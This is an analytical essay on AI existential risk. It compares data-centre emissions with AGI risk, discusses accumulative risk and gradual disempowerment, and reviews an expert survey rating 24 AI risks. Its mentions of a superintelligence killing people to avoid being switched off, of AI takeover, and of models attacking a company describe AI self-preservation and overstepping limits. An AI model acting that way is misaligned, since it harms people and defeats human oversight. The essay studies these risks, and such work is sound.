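AI could reach that level only through extraordinary growth. If data centres' emissions doubled every five years from 2030, they would pass 25 billion tonnes a year by 2060. This assumes that operators keep finding enough power and customers, and that the electricity never gets cleaner. Growth on that scale is hard to imagine unless AI becomes so capable that it takes over much of the economy. The first premise is meant to show that nobody should expect this soon, so any support for it makes the third premise harder to defend.

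### Whether climate change is an existential risk at all

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000 from climate change, the same from nuclear war, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 from AI with goals that conflict with humanity's. He warned that any of these figures could easily be three times too high or too low. For slow processes such as climate change, the estimate covers the chance of passing the point of no return within the century, even if the worst effects come later. The slow melting of ice sheets therefore does not by itself explain why the climate estimate is so low.

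Data centres are projected to emit 400 million tonnes a year, about 0.7% of current world emissions. If climate risk were proportional to emissions, their share of Ord's 1 in 1,000 estimate would be about 1 in 150,000. Damage probably rises faster than temperature, so the true share could be several times larger. The risk from AGI would still have to be extremely small for data centres to be the bigger threat. Even if Ord had exaggerated the danger of AI a thousandfold, it would be 1 in 10,000.

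Many climate researchers would object to the 1 in 1,000 estimate itself. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue that science has neglected the worst outcomes, especially those from warming of 3°C or more by 2100. They consider it dangerous not to study whether climate change could cause worldwide collapse or even extinction. Their main concerns are famine, extreme weather, conflict and disease, which could reinforce one another. Warming could also contribute to another disaster, such as a nuclear war, or leave societies too weak to recover from one.

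The paper is a research agenda and gives no probability of extinction. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) replied in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* that studies of climate impacts already rely heavily on scenarios with implausibly high emissions. Kemp's team answered that severe warming does not require such emissions, because climate sensitivity may be higher than the central estimates. Both points can be true. UNEP's 2.8°C is a central estimate, so 3°C is well within the range of possible outcomes on current policies. But warming of 3°C could be terrible without bringing humanity close to extinction.

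Part of the disagreement concerns Ord's method. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, a post on an effective altruism forum, criticises *The Precipice* for estimating each risk's contribution as if the risks were nearly separate. If drought leads to a war in which states release engineered pathogens, a table of separate causes may count the deaths under pandemics and attribute almost nothing to climate change. Ord recognises such "risk factors", which make other catastrophes more likely, but his 1 in 1,000 estimate mostly excludes them.

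Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, apply the idea to AI and suggest that existing systems may already make other existential risks worse. This is probably the best way to defend the climate argument, because it needs neither AGI nor a direct route from heat to extinction. The data centres' emissions would still contribute little, though. If climate change raised total existential risk by ten percentage points through wars and failed harvests, a 0.7% share of that increase would be a risk of about 1 in 1,500.

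### Extinction, collapse or lasting loss

The fourth premise is weakest if "existential" means extinction. Warming would then have to kill people everywhere, including in cool regions with farmland and stored food, or help cause something else that did. Hardly anyone in the dispute thinks this is likely, although Kemp's team wants researchers to investigate it.

Collapse is easier to imagine, because several major harvests could fail in the same years, and states could fight over food or close their borders. Kemp and colleagues call an event a global catastrophe if it kills a quarter of the world's population, about two billion people, and severely disrupts critical systems such as food supply. Under Ord's definition, such an event would be existential only if the survivors could never rebuild. A hotter climate might make rebuilding harder, but nobody can reliably estimate by how much.

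Of the three, lasting loss can be interpreted most broadly. Extinct species and submerged coastlines are permanent losses, so climate change would already qualify if any irreversible loss were enough. For a low-lying island nation, the threat is existential in the ordinary sense of the word. Bostrom and Ord use a much stricter standard, which requires a drastic loss of the potential of humanity as a whole.

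Hattiangadi and colleagues don't say which meaning they intend, and they seem to use different ones for AI and the climate. For AI, they consider whether machines will "destroy humanity", but for the climate they require only that the change be "catastrophic and irreversible". A fair comparison would apply the wider standard to both. It would then include AI disasters that leave most people alive, such as a permanent AI-backed dictatorship, which the article's arguments against rogue machines do nothing to rule out.

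## The argument that smaller harms can add up to an existential catastrophe

Data centres' emissions are too small to threaten humanity on their own, as is nearly every other harm that AI causes today. Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that such harms could still do so in combination. Societies could survive fraud, surveillance, job losses or cyberattacks one at a time, but together these could leave them so fragile that one more shock would destroy them permanently.

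### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, uses the term "accumulative existential risk" for the risk that smaller harms add up to an existential catastrophe. Most writers on AI and extinction have had in mind decisive risk, the risk that one abrupt event ends humanity or its prospects. In Bostrom's thought experiment, a superintelligent system told to make paperclips kills people so that they can't switch it off, then uses their bodies as raw material. A single system causes the catastrophe, and nobody can stop it once it has started.

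In the accumulative version, many separate AI systems each damage part of society, and the damage spreads through the links between the economy, politics and the military. Over the years this wears down society's resilience, its ability to absorb a shock and recover. Eventually a triggering event causes what Kasirzadeh calls "unrecoverable collapse". Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total does great damage.

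Social harms don't accumulate as reliably as carbon dioxide, though, because societies repair damage. Suppose a society starts with 100 points of resilience. AI harms remove 4 points a year, and courts, schools, engineers and regulators restore 4, so the damage never accumulates. But if the harms also weaken those institutions, so that they restore only 2 points a year, the society is down to 50 after 25 years. A 60-point shock, which it would once have survived, would now destroy it. These numbers are invented, but the argument only works if harms outpace repairs for a long time.

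### The perfect storm

Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040 called the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

By then, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made sensible public debate nearly impossible. AI assistants learn how each user responds and adjust how they pressure them, and people can't be sure that a message from a relative is genuine. Criminals hijack internet-connected fridges and mirrors to break into homes, then link the devices into networks that attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens.

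In one scenario, governments watch their citizens more closely. Citizens resist, and governments respond with still more surveillance, until people start to censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Plans for a universal basic income fall short because companies resist the taxes that would fund it, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and trading algorithms make market swings worse.

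Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts leave billions of people without power and cut off essential services. Financial markets, already unstable, crash. Protests and riots follow, and years of disinformation make people too suspicious of one another to restore order. Faulty AI systems further disrupt hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

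*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) describes in more detail how a society could lose its ability to repair itself. It treats government as a loop in which institutions take in information, act on it and learn from the results. A government that can't tell what is going wrong will struggle to fix it. The paper lists seven ways AI could weaken the loop, including floods of information, congested bureaucracies and authorities whose decisions nobody can audit.

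The scenario makes the interactions easy to picture, but its trigger may be too large to illustrate Kasirzadeh's hypothesis that a modest shock could bring down a weakened society. A simultaneous attack on three continents' grids might devastate even a healthy one. Showing that the earlier harms mattered would require comparing the same attack with and without them. Kasirzadeh recommends computer simulations for future work. The deadlier pathogens raise a similar problem, because an engineered pandemic could be a decisive catastrophe even without unemployment or propaganda.

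The environment plays almost no part in this argument. Kasirzadeh lists energy use among AI's social risks but leaves it out of the scenario's five groups of harms. Energy use could plausibly contribute through the power grid, since data centres that use up spare generating capacity leave less for an emergency.

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) breaks a closely related argument into three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, their interaction will make the total much worse than their sum, and the total will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. AI already causes several kinds of harm. It is easy to believe that harms would interact in particular cases. For example, the WannaCry cyberattack cost Britain's health service £92 million, and a similar attack during a pandemic would probably have cost more.

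The third claim is much harder to support. If someone gave the first claim a 90% chance, the second 50% and the third 1% assuming the others were true, the overall risk would be 0.45%. Raising the third figure to 10% would make the risk ten times higher, while certainty about the first two would only roughly double it. Bales aims to show only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to study, and sets aside ways AI might help, such as better defences against cyberattacks.

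### Losing influence without a collapse

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a catastrophe that could happen slowly, without a collapse. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials has to keep enough of them healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. If AI could do nearly all this work better and more cheaply, that need would disappear.

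In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI did the work, the money would go elsewhere, and companies would serve whoever had it. A firm that insisted on human managers would lose to faster rivals.

Culture has also depended on people to spread it, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and respond to material could keep a harmful ideology going without a healthy community of followers.

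Kulveit and colleagues compare AI's potential effect on states to that of oil revenue. Governments that don't depend on taxing their citizens have less reason to listen to them. Revenue from AI could have the same effect, and automated security forces would remove another limit on governments, because human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive a change in where the government's money comes from.

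Remedies in one area can create problems in another. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, which would keep people fed but make them dependent on a state that no longer needed them.

The milder outcome is relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than today but have less and less say over what happens. The more extreme outcome is absolute disempowerment, in which they can't meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy. Environmental harm could contribute to this second outcome. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50% chance that humanity gradually hands control to AI and dies out through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or all three. That figure is a personal judgement. The process could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

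### Two meanings of "decisive"

Grey and Segerie also distinguish decisive from accumulative risks, but they classify both as systemic risks. Their other two categories are misuse and misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals people did not intend). A superintelligence that seizes power, Kasirzadeh's main example of a decisive risk, therefore falls under misalignment rather than systemic risk.

Grey and Segerie describe a decisive systemic risk as a rapid chain of failures between connected systems. A small example they give is the 2010 "flash crash", in which trading algorithms reacted to one another and caused a trillion-dollar market drop within minutes. Their accumulative risks are the erosion of shared knowledge, concentration of power, mass unemployment, the permanent entrenchment of today's values, and the loss of human skills through dependence on AI.

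| Scenario | In Kasirzadeh's terms | In Grey and Segerie's terms |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence suddenly takes over | Decisive | Misalignment |
| Years of damage, then a grid attack causes collapse | Accumulative | Decisive systemic risk |
| People slowly lose influence, with no collapse | Outside the definition, which requires a triggering event | Accumulative systemic risk |

The grid attack moves into Grey and Segerie's "decisive" category because their decisive failures also have an identifiable trigger after a build-up of vulnerability. Two experts could therefore agree that "accumulative" risk is serious while one is thinking of a sudden breakdown and the other of a prosperous society that people no longer control. Chin avoids some of this confusion by listing sudden and gradual loss of control as separate catastrophic risks.

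Classifying these harms as systemic matters in practice because tests of one model at a time, which the EU's code of practice relies on, could miss damage that many systems cause together. Kasirzadeh proposes central oversight of the most advanced AI, similar to nuclear non-proliferation, along with a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share what they find.

### Why the damage might be permanent

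A collapse is existential only if humanity never recovers. To the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected. Covid-19 began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. This connection explains why a collapse might leave no unaffected neighbour to help, but not why the survivors couldn't rebuild over the following centuries. Grey and Segerie, who take existential risk from AI seriously, cite research that considers an unrecoverable collapse possible but extremely unlikely.

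A long blackout would also shut down many of the data centres that run the surveillance, propaganda and automated trading. Something else, such as a nuclear war, an engineered disease or a ruined climate, would have to keep the survivors from rebuilding. The smaller harms would then be risk factors in Ord's sense.

Gradual disempowerment explains permanence better, because the system that excludes people keeps running. Strikes don't work if employers no longer need the strikers. Automated police could stop a protest before it grew, and a country that returned power to its citizens might fall behind rivals that didn't. Grey and Segerie point out that abolishing slavery and winning votes for women required movements that could shift power. Governments with near-perfect surveillance might have prevented both.

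But gradual disempowerment requires AI that can replace people in almost every important role, including government. The perfect storm could happen with much less capable AI, so doubts about whether artificial general intelligence is near weaken Kulveit and colleagues' argument much more than Kasirzadeh's. Grey and Segerie cite an economic estimate of a 33% chance that wages will fall below subsistence level within 20 years. Even such a fall would not make disempowerment permanent if people could still vote for a share of the wealth.

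Whether relative disempowerment is an existential catastrophe depends partly on values. Kulveit and colleagues think losing control of the economy would be an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's quality of life fell. Someone who cares mainly about how well people live might find that outcome disappointing but far from catastrophic.

### How people might resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both arguments portray society as too passive, because they include only feedback that makes the danger worse and leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as resistance from workers. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers more recently went on strike for limits on AI. People who lose their jobs to AI may be highly skilled and therefore better able to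 organise.

Differences between countries also make it less likely that AI will disempower people everywhere in the same way and at the same time, which a permanent global catastrophe would seem to require. The EU, for example, has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government keeps tight control over technology companies.

The criticism is a little too strong. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and citizens in the perfect storm scenario resist surveillance, although their resistance only leads to more of it. Kulveit and colleagues explain why a revolution might fail. They also argue that countries that held back would lose out to their competitors, so national differences might not last.

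Jedlička also accepts that resistance might not save anyone. A government could crush a revolt and become more secure, and society could follow the gradual path for a long time before any unrest broke out. Jedlička warns against survivorship bias, the mistake of trusting past luck because only the survivors are around to judge it. History gives some reason to expect resistance, but the machine-breakers had little lasting effect on the spread of machines.

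### What evidence could count against it

A defender of the argument can say that the damage is still building up if no collapse has happened by 2040, and can call any improvement a temporary recovery. Kasirzadeh leaves it to future research to set the level at which accumulated harm becomes critical. CeSIA, the French AI safety centre that publishes Grey and Segerie's work as an online textbook, adds that no clear line separates helpful AI influence from dangerous dependence.

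Kasirzadeh sees the hypothesis's complexity as an advantage, since real societies are complex and the paperclip story leaves out most of that complexity. That is a good reason to study interactions, but a realistic description can still be too vague to test.

Parts of the argument are testable. If resilience is eroding, power grids, markets and public trust should take longer to recover from shocks of similar size. If recovery times stayed the same or became shorter as AI spread, the argument that harms accumulate would weaken. Researchers would have to separate AI's effects from those of wars, ageing equipment and other changes, and choose their measures in advance.

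Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, the proportion of popular culture that people create, and the complexity of new laws. The central claim is that people lose influence when systems stop needing their work. This would look doubtful if AI came to do most office work but wages kept their share of national income and voters could still change government policy. The national employment studies in the second International AI Safety Report are weak evidence either way, because AI had not yet replaced most workers.

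Even a good test showing that harms interact would not show that they end in extinction or permanent collapse. Decisive risk has the same problem, since years without an AI takeover don't prove that one can't happen. Warnings can also prevent what they predict. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations of advanced AI change society enough to redirect the technology. If fear of disempowerment led to laws that prevented it, the absence of a catastrophe would not show that the fear had been mistaken.

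### Whether present harms matter in themselves

Kasirzadeh hopes the accumulative view can bring together people who fear extinction from AI and people who focus on its social harms, who often disagree. In a 2023 interview, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said his worries differed from the ethical concerns of the researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". If discrimination, surveillance and disinformation can weaken a society until it collapses, people who fear extinction have a reason to work on them now. Kasirzadeh wants research on how social harms compound to receive as much attention as research on superintelligence.

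This argument could lead people to treat present harms as important only for what they might cause later. An applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool has suffered an injustice, whether or not the tool makes civilisation more fragile. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not every social risk has existential implications. If officials ranked harms by their contribution to collapse, they could rank mistreatment of a small minority last because the victims had too little power to destabilise anything.

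In the 2026 conference paper *Does the focus on the existential risks of AI detract from attention*, Orwat, Staab and Gazos observe that the EU's list of systemic risks includes several dangers that people often discuss as existential, but attributes them to individual AI companies or users. They think this misses systemic effects, such as rebound effects, failures that cascade along value chains, and human rights violations whose severity rises out of proportion to their cause.

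The three researchers, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, agree that studying such processes could help connect systemic and existential risk. They see possible links for safety, security and environmental protection, but regard the question as open for fundamental rights and democracy. They argue that researchers should not give rights and democracy less attention for that reason, because doing so could create trade-offs or leave gaps in governance. This argument is about what researchers ought to study and does not depend on whether existential risk has actually drawn attention away from other problems.

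Orwat and colleagues also want researchers to examine damage to rights and democracy as potentially catastrophic if it gradually accumulates. They define systemic risks as threats to society's goals, and a democracy that slowly stops working has failed at one of those goals even if everyone survives. This definition offers a reply to critics who might object that rights are still being judged by the standard of catastrophe. Democracy may also be more closely linked to existential risk than they suggest, since elections, courts and a free press help a society notice and correct its mistakes.

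*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) uses "accumulative" to describe harm that develops through people's repeated interactions with AI, without making extinction the end point. Such harm deserves sustained attention alongside existential risk. Events that people can easily picture tend to attract more concern than slow changes spread over millions of conversations.

A harm can matter both in itself and for what it may cause. For example, a city repairs a leaking gas pipe because the gas is making a family ill and because the street could explode. These reasons conflict only when money is short and another pipe is more likely to explode but is making nobody ill. Kasirzadeh's framework does not provide a way to choose in such a case.

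Kasirzadeh also allows for a weaker version, accumulative catastrophic risk, which drops the claim that recovery is impossible. Most of the practical proposals would still apply. A regulator would have reason to check whether fraud, job losses and attacks on infrastructure were making one another worse, even without believing that humanity could die out as a result.

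## A survey that put 24 AI risks on one scale

Officials can't deal with every AI risk at once, so they need a way to compare them. To provide one, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland sorted published AI risks into a catalogue and asked 272 specialists to rate its categories on a single scale. Environmental harm and dangerous AI capabilities received surprisingly similar ratings, partly because of how the scale defines a catastrophe.

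### The AI Risk Repository

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a catalogue of 1,725 risks collected from 74 existing frameworks (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, *The AI Risk Repository*, 2026). It classifies each risk by its cause (people or AI systems, intentional or not, before or after release) and by its type. The types form seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains.

| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
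| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| 2. Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security weaknesses in AI systems |
| 3. Misinformation | False information; loss of a shared sense of reality |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence; weapons and cyberattacks; fraud and scams |
| 5. Human–computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
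| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Power centralisation; inequality and unemployment; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | Misalignment; dangerous capabilities; lack of robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare; multi-agent risks |

Power centralisation and environmental harm share a domain, while misalignment and dangerous capabilities are in the system safety domain. Existential risk has no subdomain because the repository does not record how likely or severe a risk is. The repository also leaves out interactions between risks, which are central to Kasirzadeh's argument about accumulating harms.

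The definition of environmental harm is fairly narrow and covers mostly AI's direct footprint. It refers to harm from developing and operating AI systems, and its examples are data centres' energy use and the materials and carbon footprint of hardware. An oil company's use of AI to find a new field, one of Schön and colleagues' main cases, would count only if "operating" were read broadly.

The average framework covered only 8 of the 24 subdomains, so a company that relied on just one could easily overlook most of them. But how often a risk appears in the frameworks is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Slattery and colleagues called for an assessment of the risks' likelihood and severity, and several of them then helped carry it out.

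### How the experts rated the risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's ratings and written reasons, and can then change their answers. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them.

Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 163 were eligible to rate lack of transparency but only 34 to rate environmental harm, the smallest group for any risk.

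For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely each level was over the five years to late 2030. The scale covered ten areas of harm, including these three:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Environmental damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor and reversible |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000–$1 million | At least partly reversible |
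| 3. Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million–$100 million | Long-term or ecosystem-level |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion | Widespread ecosystem collapse, extinct species |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | More than $100 billion | Devastation of a continent, or global ecological collapse |

The other seven areas were infrastructure, property, toxic content, discrimination, human rights, democracy and privacy. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts were to use the highest level that applied, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study.

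The experts did this for two scenarios. Under business as usual, companies and governments continue existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. Under pragmatic mitigations, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the second description short, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies.

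The answers produce two measures for each risk. One is the average number of points that experts gave to the catastrophic level, which serves as the chance of catastrophe. The other is mean severity, which multiplies each level's number by its probability and adds up the results. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of a risk with a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% minor, 30% substantial, 15% severe and 5% catastrophic:

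(0.20 × 1) + (0.30 × 2) + (0.30 × 3) + (0.15 × 4) + (0.05 × 5) = 2.55

Mean severity gives equal weight to every step on the scale. Going from severe to catastrophic might mean millions more deaths, but it adds one point, the same as going from negligible to minor, which might mean a few more injuries.

### The main results

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. Under pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 were still at 5% or more.

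| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 7% |

Inequality and unemployment was the fifth risk to stay above 10%, at 11%. The business-as-usual figure for environmental harm and the second figure for false information come from the trade publication PPC Land.

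The estimates are too imprecise to support a strict ranking. The 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities runs from 16.9% to 26.4%, and the one for power centralisation from 12.1% to 24.8%, so another group of experts could easily have put them in a different order. The five highest mean severities were nearly tied, all between 3.44 and 3.49. Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a reference level for comparing the risks and say that small changes to the scale could move some of them across it.

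Some of the risks also overlap. An AI model that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If its developer had released it too early to beat a rival, competitive dynamics would have played a part too. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the press release for the study, warns readers not to combine the percentages into an overall figure. With 18 risks at 10% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent (1 − 0.9^18), but 10% if they all described the same event.

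The experts' personal worries were more scattered. When asked which three risks concerned them most, they could choose from the whole list, including risks outside their own field. Of the experts, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% chose power centralisation and 22.1% chose disinformation and influence. Loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous capabilities each got 21.6%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but 20th by severity, so the experts seem to worry about some things that the severity scale doesn't measure well.

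### Where environmental harm ranked

The experts gave environmental harm a 17% chance of causing catastrophe under business as usual, which ranked it fourth at best, behind dangerous capabilities, weapons and power centralisation. It was outside the top five both by mean severity and as a personal concern, so fewer than 22% of the experts chose it.

Environmental harm had an unusual combination of scores, with a lower mean severity than false information but a higher chance of catastrophe. This is only possible if the experts also put more weight on the lower severity levels for environmental harm, so their estimates for it were more spread out.

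The experts were similarly split in their written comments. One called the environment a top risk because it was already in serious trouble, AI was making things worse, and nobody was likely to act in the current political situation. Another thought the damage would stay minor or moderate at companies with efficient equipment and good environmental management. A third considered everyone highly vulnerable because data centres take land and water and strain the power grid.

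The experts may have disagreed partly because they were rating different things. One considered insurers extremely vulnerable because natural disasters were changing too fast for their risk models, but that danger comes from climate change as a whole, to which AI contributes very little. Someone who rated the state of the environment would give a much higher figure than someone who rated only the damage AI adds. This is the attribution problem described by Schön and colleagues, and an expert on another risk also raised it, asking whether to measure harm in absolute terms or against a world without AI.

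Under pragmatic mitigations, environmental harm moved into a tie for the highest chance of catastrophe, because its score fell by only 5 percentage points while the score for dangerous capabilities fell by almost 10. Saeri and colleagues offer three possible reasons why some scores fell further than others: experts may think those risks are easier to reduce, work on them may already be under way, or scores that started higher may have had more room to fall. They say their data can't separate these explanations.

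Competitive dynamics started at almost the same level as environmental harm but dropped to 7%, so the starting point can't explain the difference between them. The experts apparently expected moderate measures to do less about data centres than about the AI race. One wrote that large models and heavy infrastructure would keep consuming energy and straining resources. But different groups of experts rated the two risks, and with only 34 people eligible to rate the environment, a few pessimists could account for much of the gap.

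### How the scale shapes the result

A risk reaches the catastrophic level if it does enough damage in any one of the ten areas. The level therefore includes human extinction, a permanent worldwide dictatorship and losses of $100 billion, roughly a thousandth of the world's annual economic output. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these are not equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be grouped with more than 100 million deaths.

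Counting ten areas also raises the totals. A risk with a 2% chance of reaching the top level in each of ten independent areas would have an 18% chance of reaching it in at least one. In practice the areas are linked, so the figure would be lower.

The $100 billion threshold for financial losses can be easy to meet. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers who earned $100,000 each were out of work for a year, they would lose $100 billion. That would count as a catastrophe on the scale even if the economy as a whole was doing well. Other experts spread the $100 billion over five years, which makes the threshold $20 billion a year, and said that AI-assisted scams and cyberattacks had already passed it. Anyone who read the scale this way was partly describing present-day harms when they estimated the "chance of catastrophe".

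The threshold was going to be $10 billion, but six people who tested the survey before it began found that too low because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. Saeri and colleagues raised it to $100 billion but kept $10 billion as the upper limit of the severe level, so a loss between the two, such as $50 billion, fits no level. One expert asked where to put such losses.

Pollution would reach the top level as environmental damage if it devastated a continent, but it could also get there as a financial loss by costing only $100 billion. The following calculation, which is not part of the study, illustrates how close pollution from AI might come to that amount.

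Under Aczel and colleagues' projections, AI's emissions reach about 160 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2030. If emissions per unit of electricity stay constant from 2025 to 2030, the 2025 figure was about 38 million tonnes. If annual emissions also grow by the same amount each year, the five-year total is about 495 million tonnes.

The social cost of carbon is an estimate of all the damage that one extra tonne does, including damage many decades later. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency published a central estimate of $190 a tonne for emissions in 2020, in 2020 dollars. At that price, the result depends on which emissions an expert includes:

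| What the expert includes | Emissions | Cost at $190 a tonne | Level by financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in 2030 only | 160 million tonnes | $30 billion | None (between severe and catastrophic) |
| AI over five years | 495 million tonnes | $94 billion | None (just below catastrophic) |
| All data centres over five years | 1,470 million tonnes | $279 billion | Catastrophic |

Adjusted for inflation since 2020, the $94 billion would exceed the threshold. But under the formula from the discussion of the AI race and the climate, the same 495 million tonnes would warm the planet by only about 0.0002°C, far too little to devastate a continent.

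An expert could reasonably reject this calculation. The scale refers to direct financial losses at its lower levels, whereas the social cost of carbon includes indirect damage, most of which would come after 2030. An expert who counted future damage might consider a catastrophe almost certain, while one who counted only direct losses before 2030 might give it no chance. If 6 of 34 experts took the first view and 28 the second, the average would be about 18%, although no individual estimate would be close to that.

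### What a stricter threshold would change

A different threshold can reverse the order of two risks. Suppose one has a 20% chance of causing $100 billion in damage but could never kill a large share of humanity, while another has a 12% chance of causing that much damage and a 1% chance of killing 800 million people. The first ranks higher on this survey's scale but lower on one that counts only events killing at least 800 million people. The figures are invented, but the first risk resembles environmental harm from data centres and the second an engineered pandemic.

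Chin, one of the survey's many co-authors, also counts environmental risk as catastrophic, but the harm in Chin's own examples is much greater than a $100 billion cost. Environmental risk can therefore appear on both lists of catastrophes while referring to different amounts of harm.

Forecasting tournaments, in which participants estimate the chances of future events, have produced far lower figures. Saeri and colleagues report tournament estimates of 0.01–0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, while the experts they surveyed put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at 21.5%. They attribute the gap to their more lenient definition of catastrophe. Their survey required one million deaths or a large enough loss of another kind, whereas the tournaments required, for example, about 800 million deaths.

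The threshold may not explain the whole gap, because different people answered. In research on long-range forecasting, specialists have often given extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records have. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to ask both groups the same question in the same words, since wording can also change the answers.

The paper also says its results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. This is weak support, because a 20% estimate would agree with a 2% one by that standard. The platform question it cites has a threshold of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses, which is lower than the survey's for deaths but higher for money.

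News coverage can blur these distinctions. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens with a one-in-five chance that AI will acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do harm on a scale that "could kill millions", and mentions the $100 billion alternative further down. It lists the five risks with the highest mean severity, not the highest chance of catastrophe, so it includes false information (12.8%) and leaves out environmental harm (17%).

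The threshold matters for policy too. Saeri and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk-management frameworks, and they cite American guidelines for dams. Neil Thompson, one of the study's leaders, made the same comparison with nuclear power and aviation in the press release. These comparisons are fair if the catastrophe is a million deaths, but much less convincing if it is $100 billion in lost wages, a loss governments tolerate in an ordinary recession.

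### Who the experts were

Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research or policy on AI risk. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people, drawn from their own database and participants' recommendations, and 163 of them completed the survey. Other participants volunteered or heard about the survey through professional networks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* mentions bank risk managers, government policymakers, university professors and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes. Only nine people said they worked for a company developing frontier AI.

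People who choose to work on AI risk and volunteer for a survey about it are probably more worried than other AI experts. Letting them rate only their own specialities may have strengthened this effect, since someone who works on cyberattacks knows about them but also has reason to think they matter. The paper acknowledges both problems, and adds that 79% of the participants came from Europe or North America and that the experts had no forecasting record to check.

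Using general forecasters would also have drawbacks, because a good one may know very little about how AI agents interact or how hiring software discriminates. The authors chose specialists because they wanted to compare 24 technical subjects, and accepted that the probabilities might be less accurate. If all the experts exaggerated to the same degree, the ranking of the risks could still be right. But the most worried experts may be concentrated in certain fields, which would make the ranking wrong too.

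The survey's short time horizon also affects some risks more than others. Emissions from 2028 will keep warming the planet long after 2030, and Kasirzadeh's scenario of accumulating harms reaches its crisis in 2040, so a low score for 2030 doesn't rule out serious danger later. The experts also answered before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, an event that might have changed their views on dangerous capabilities.

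### From severity to priorities

The experts also rated who was vulnerable to each risk and who should deal with it. They considered AI users and the wider public the most vulnerable, but gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They thought companies that supply computing power and data were largely protected from AI risks, with a few exceptions, including environmental harm. One expert noted that disputes over land and resources were already making it harder to build data centres.

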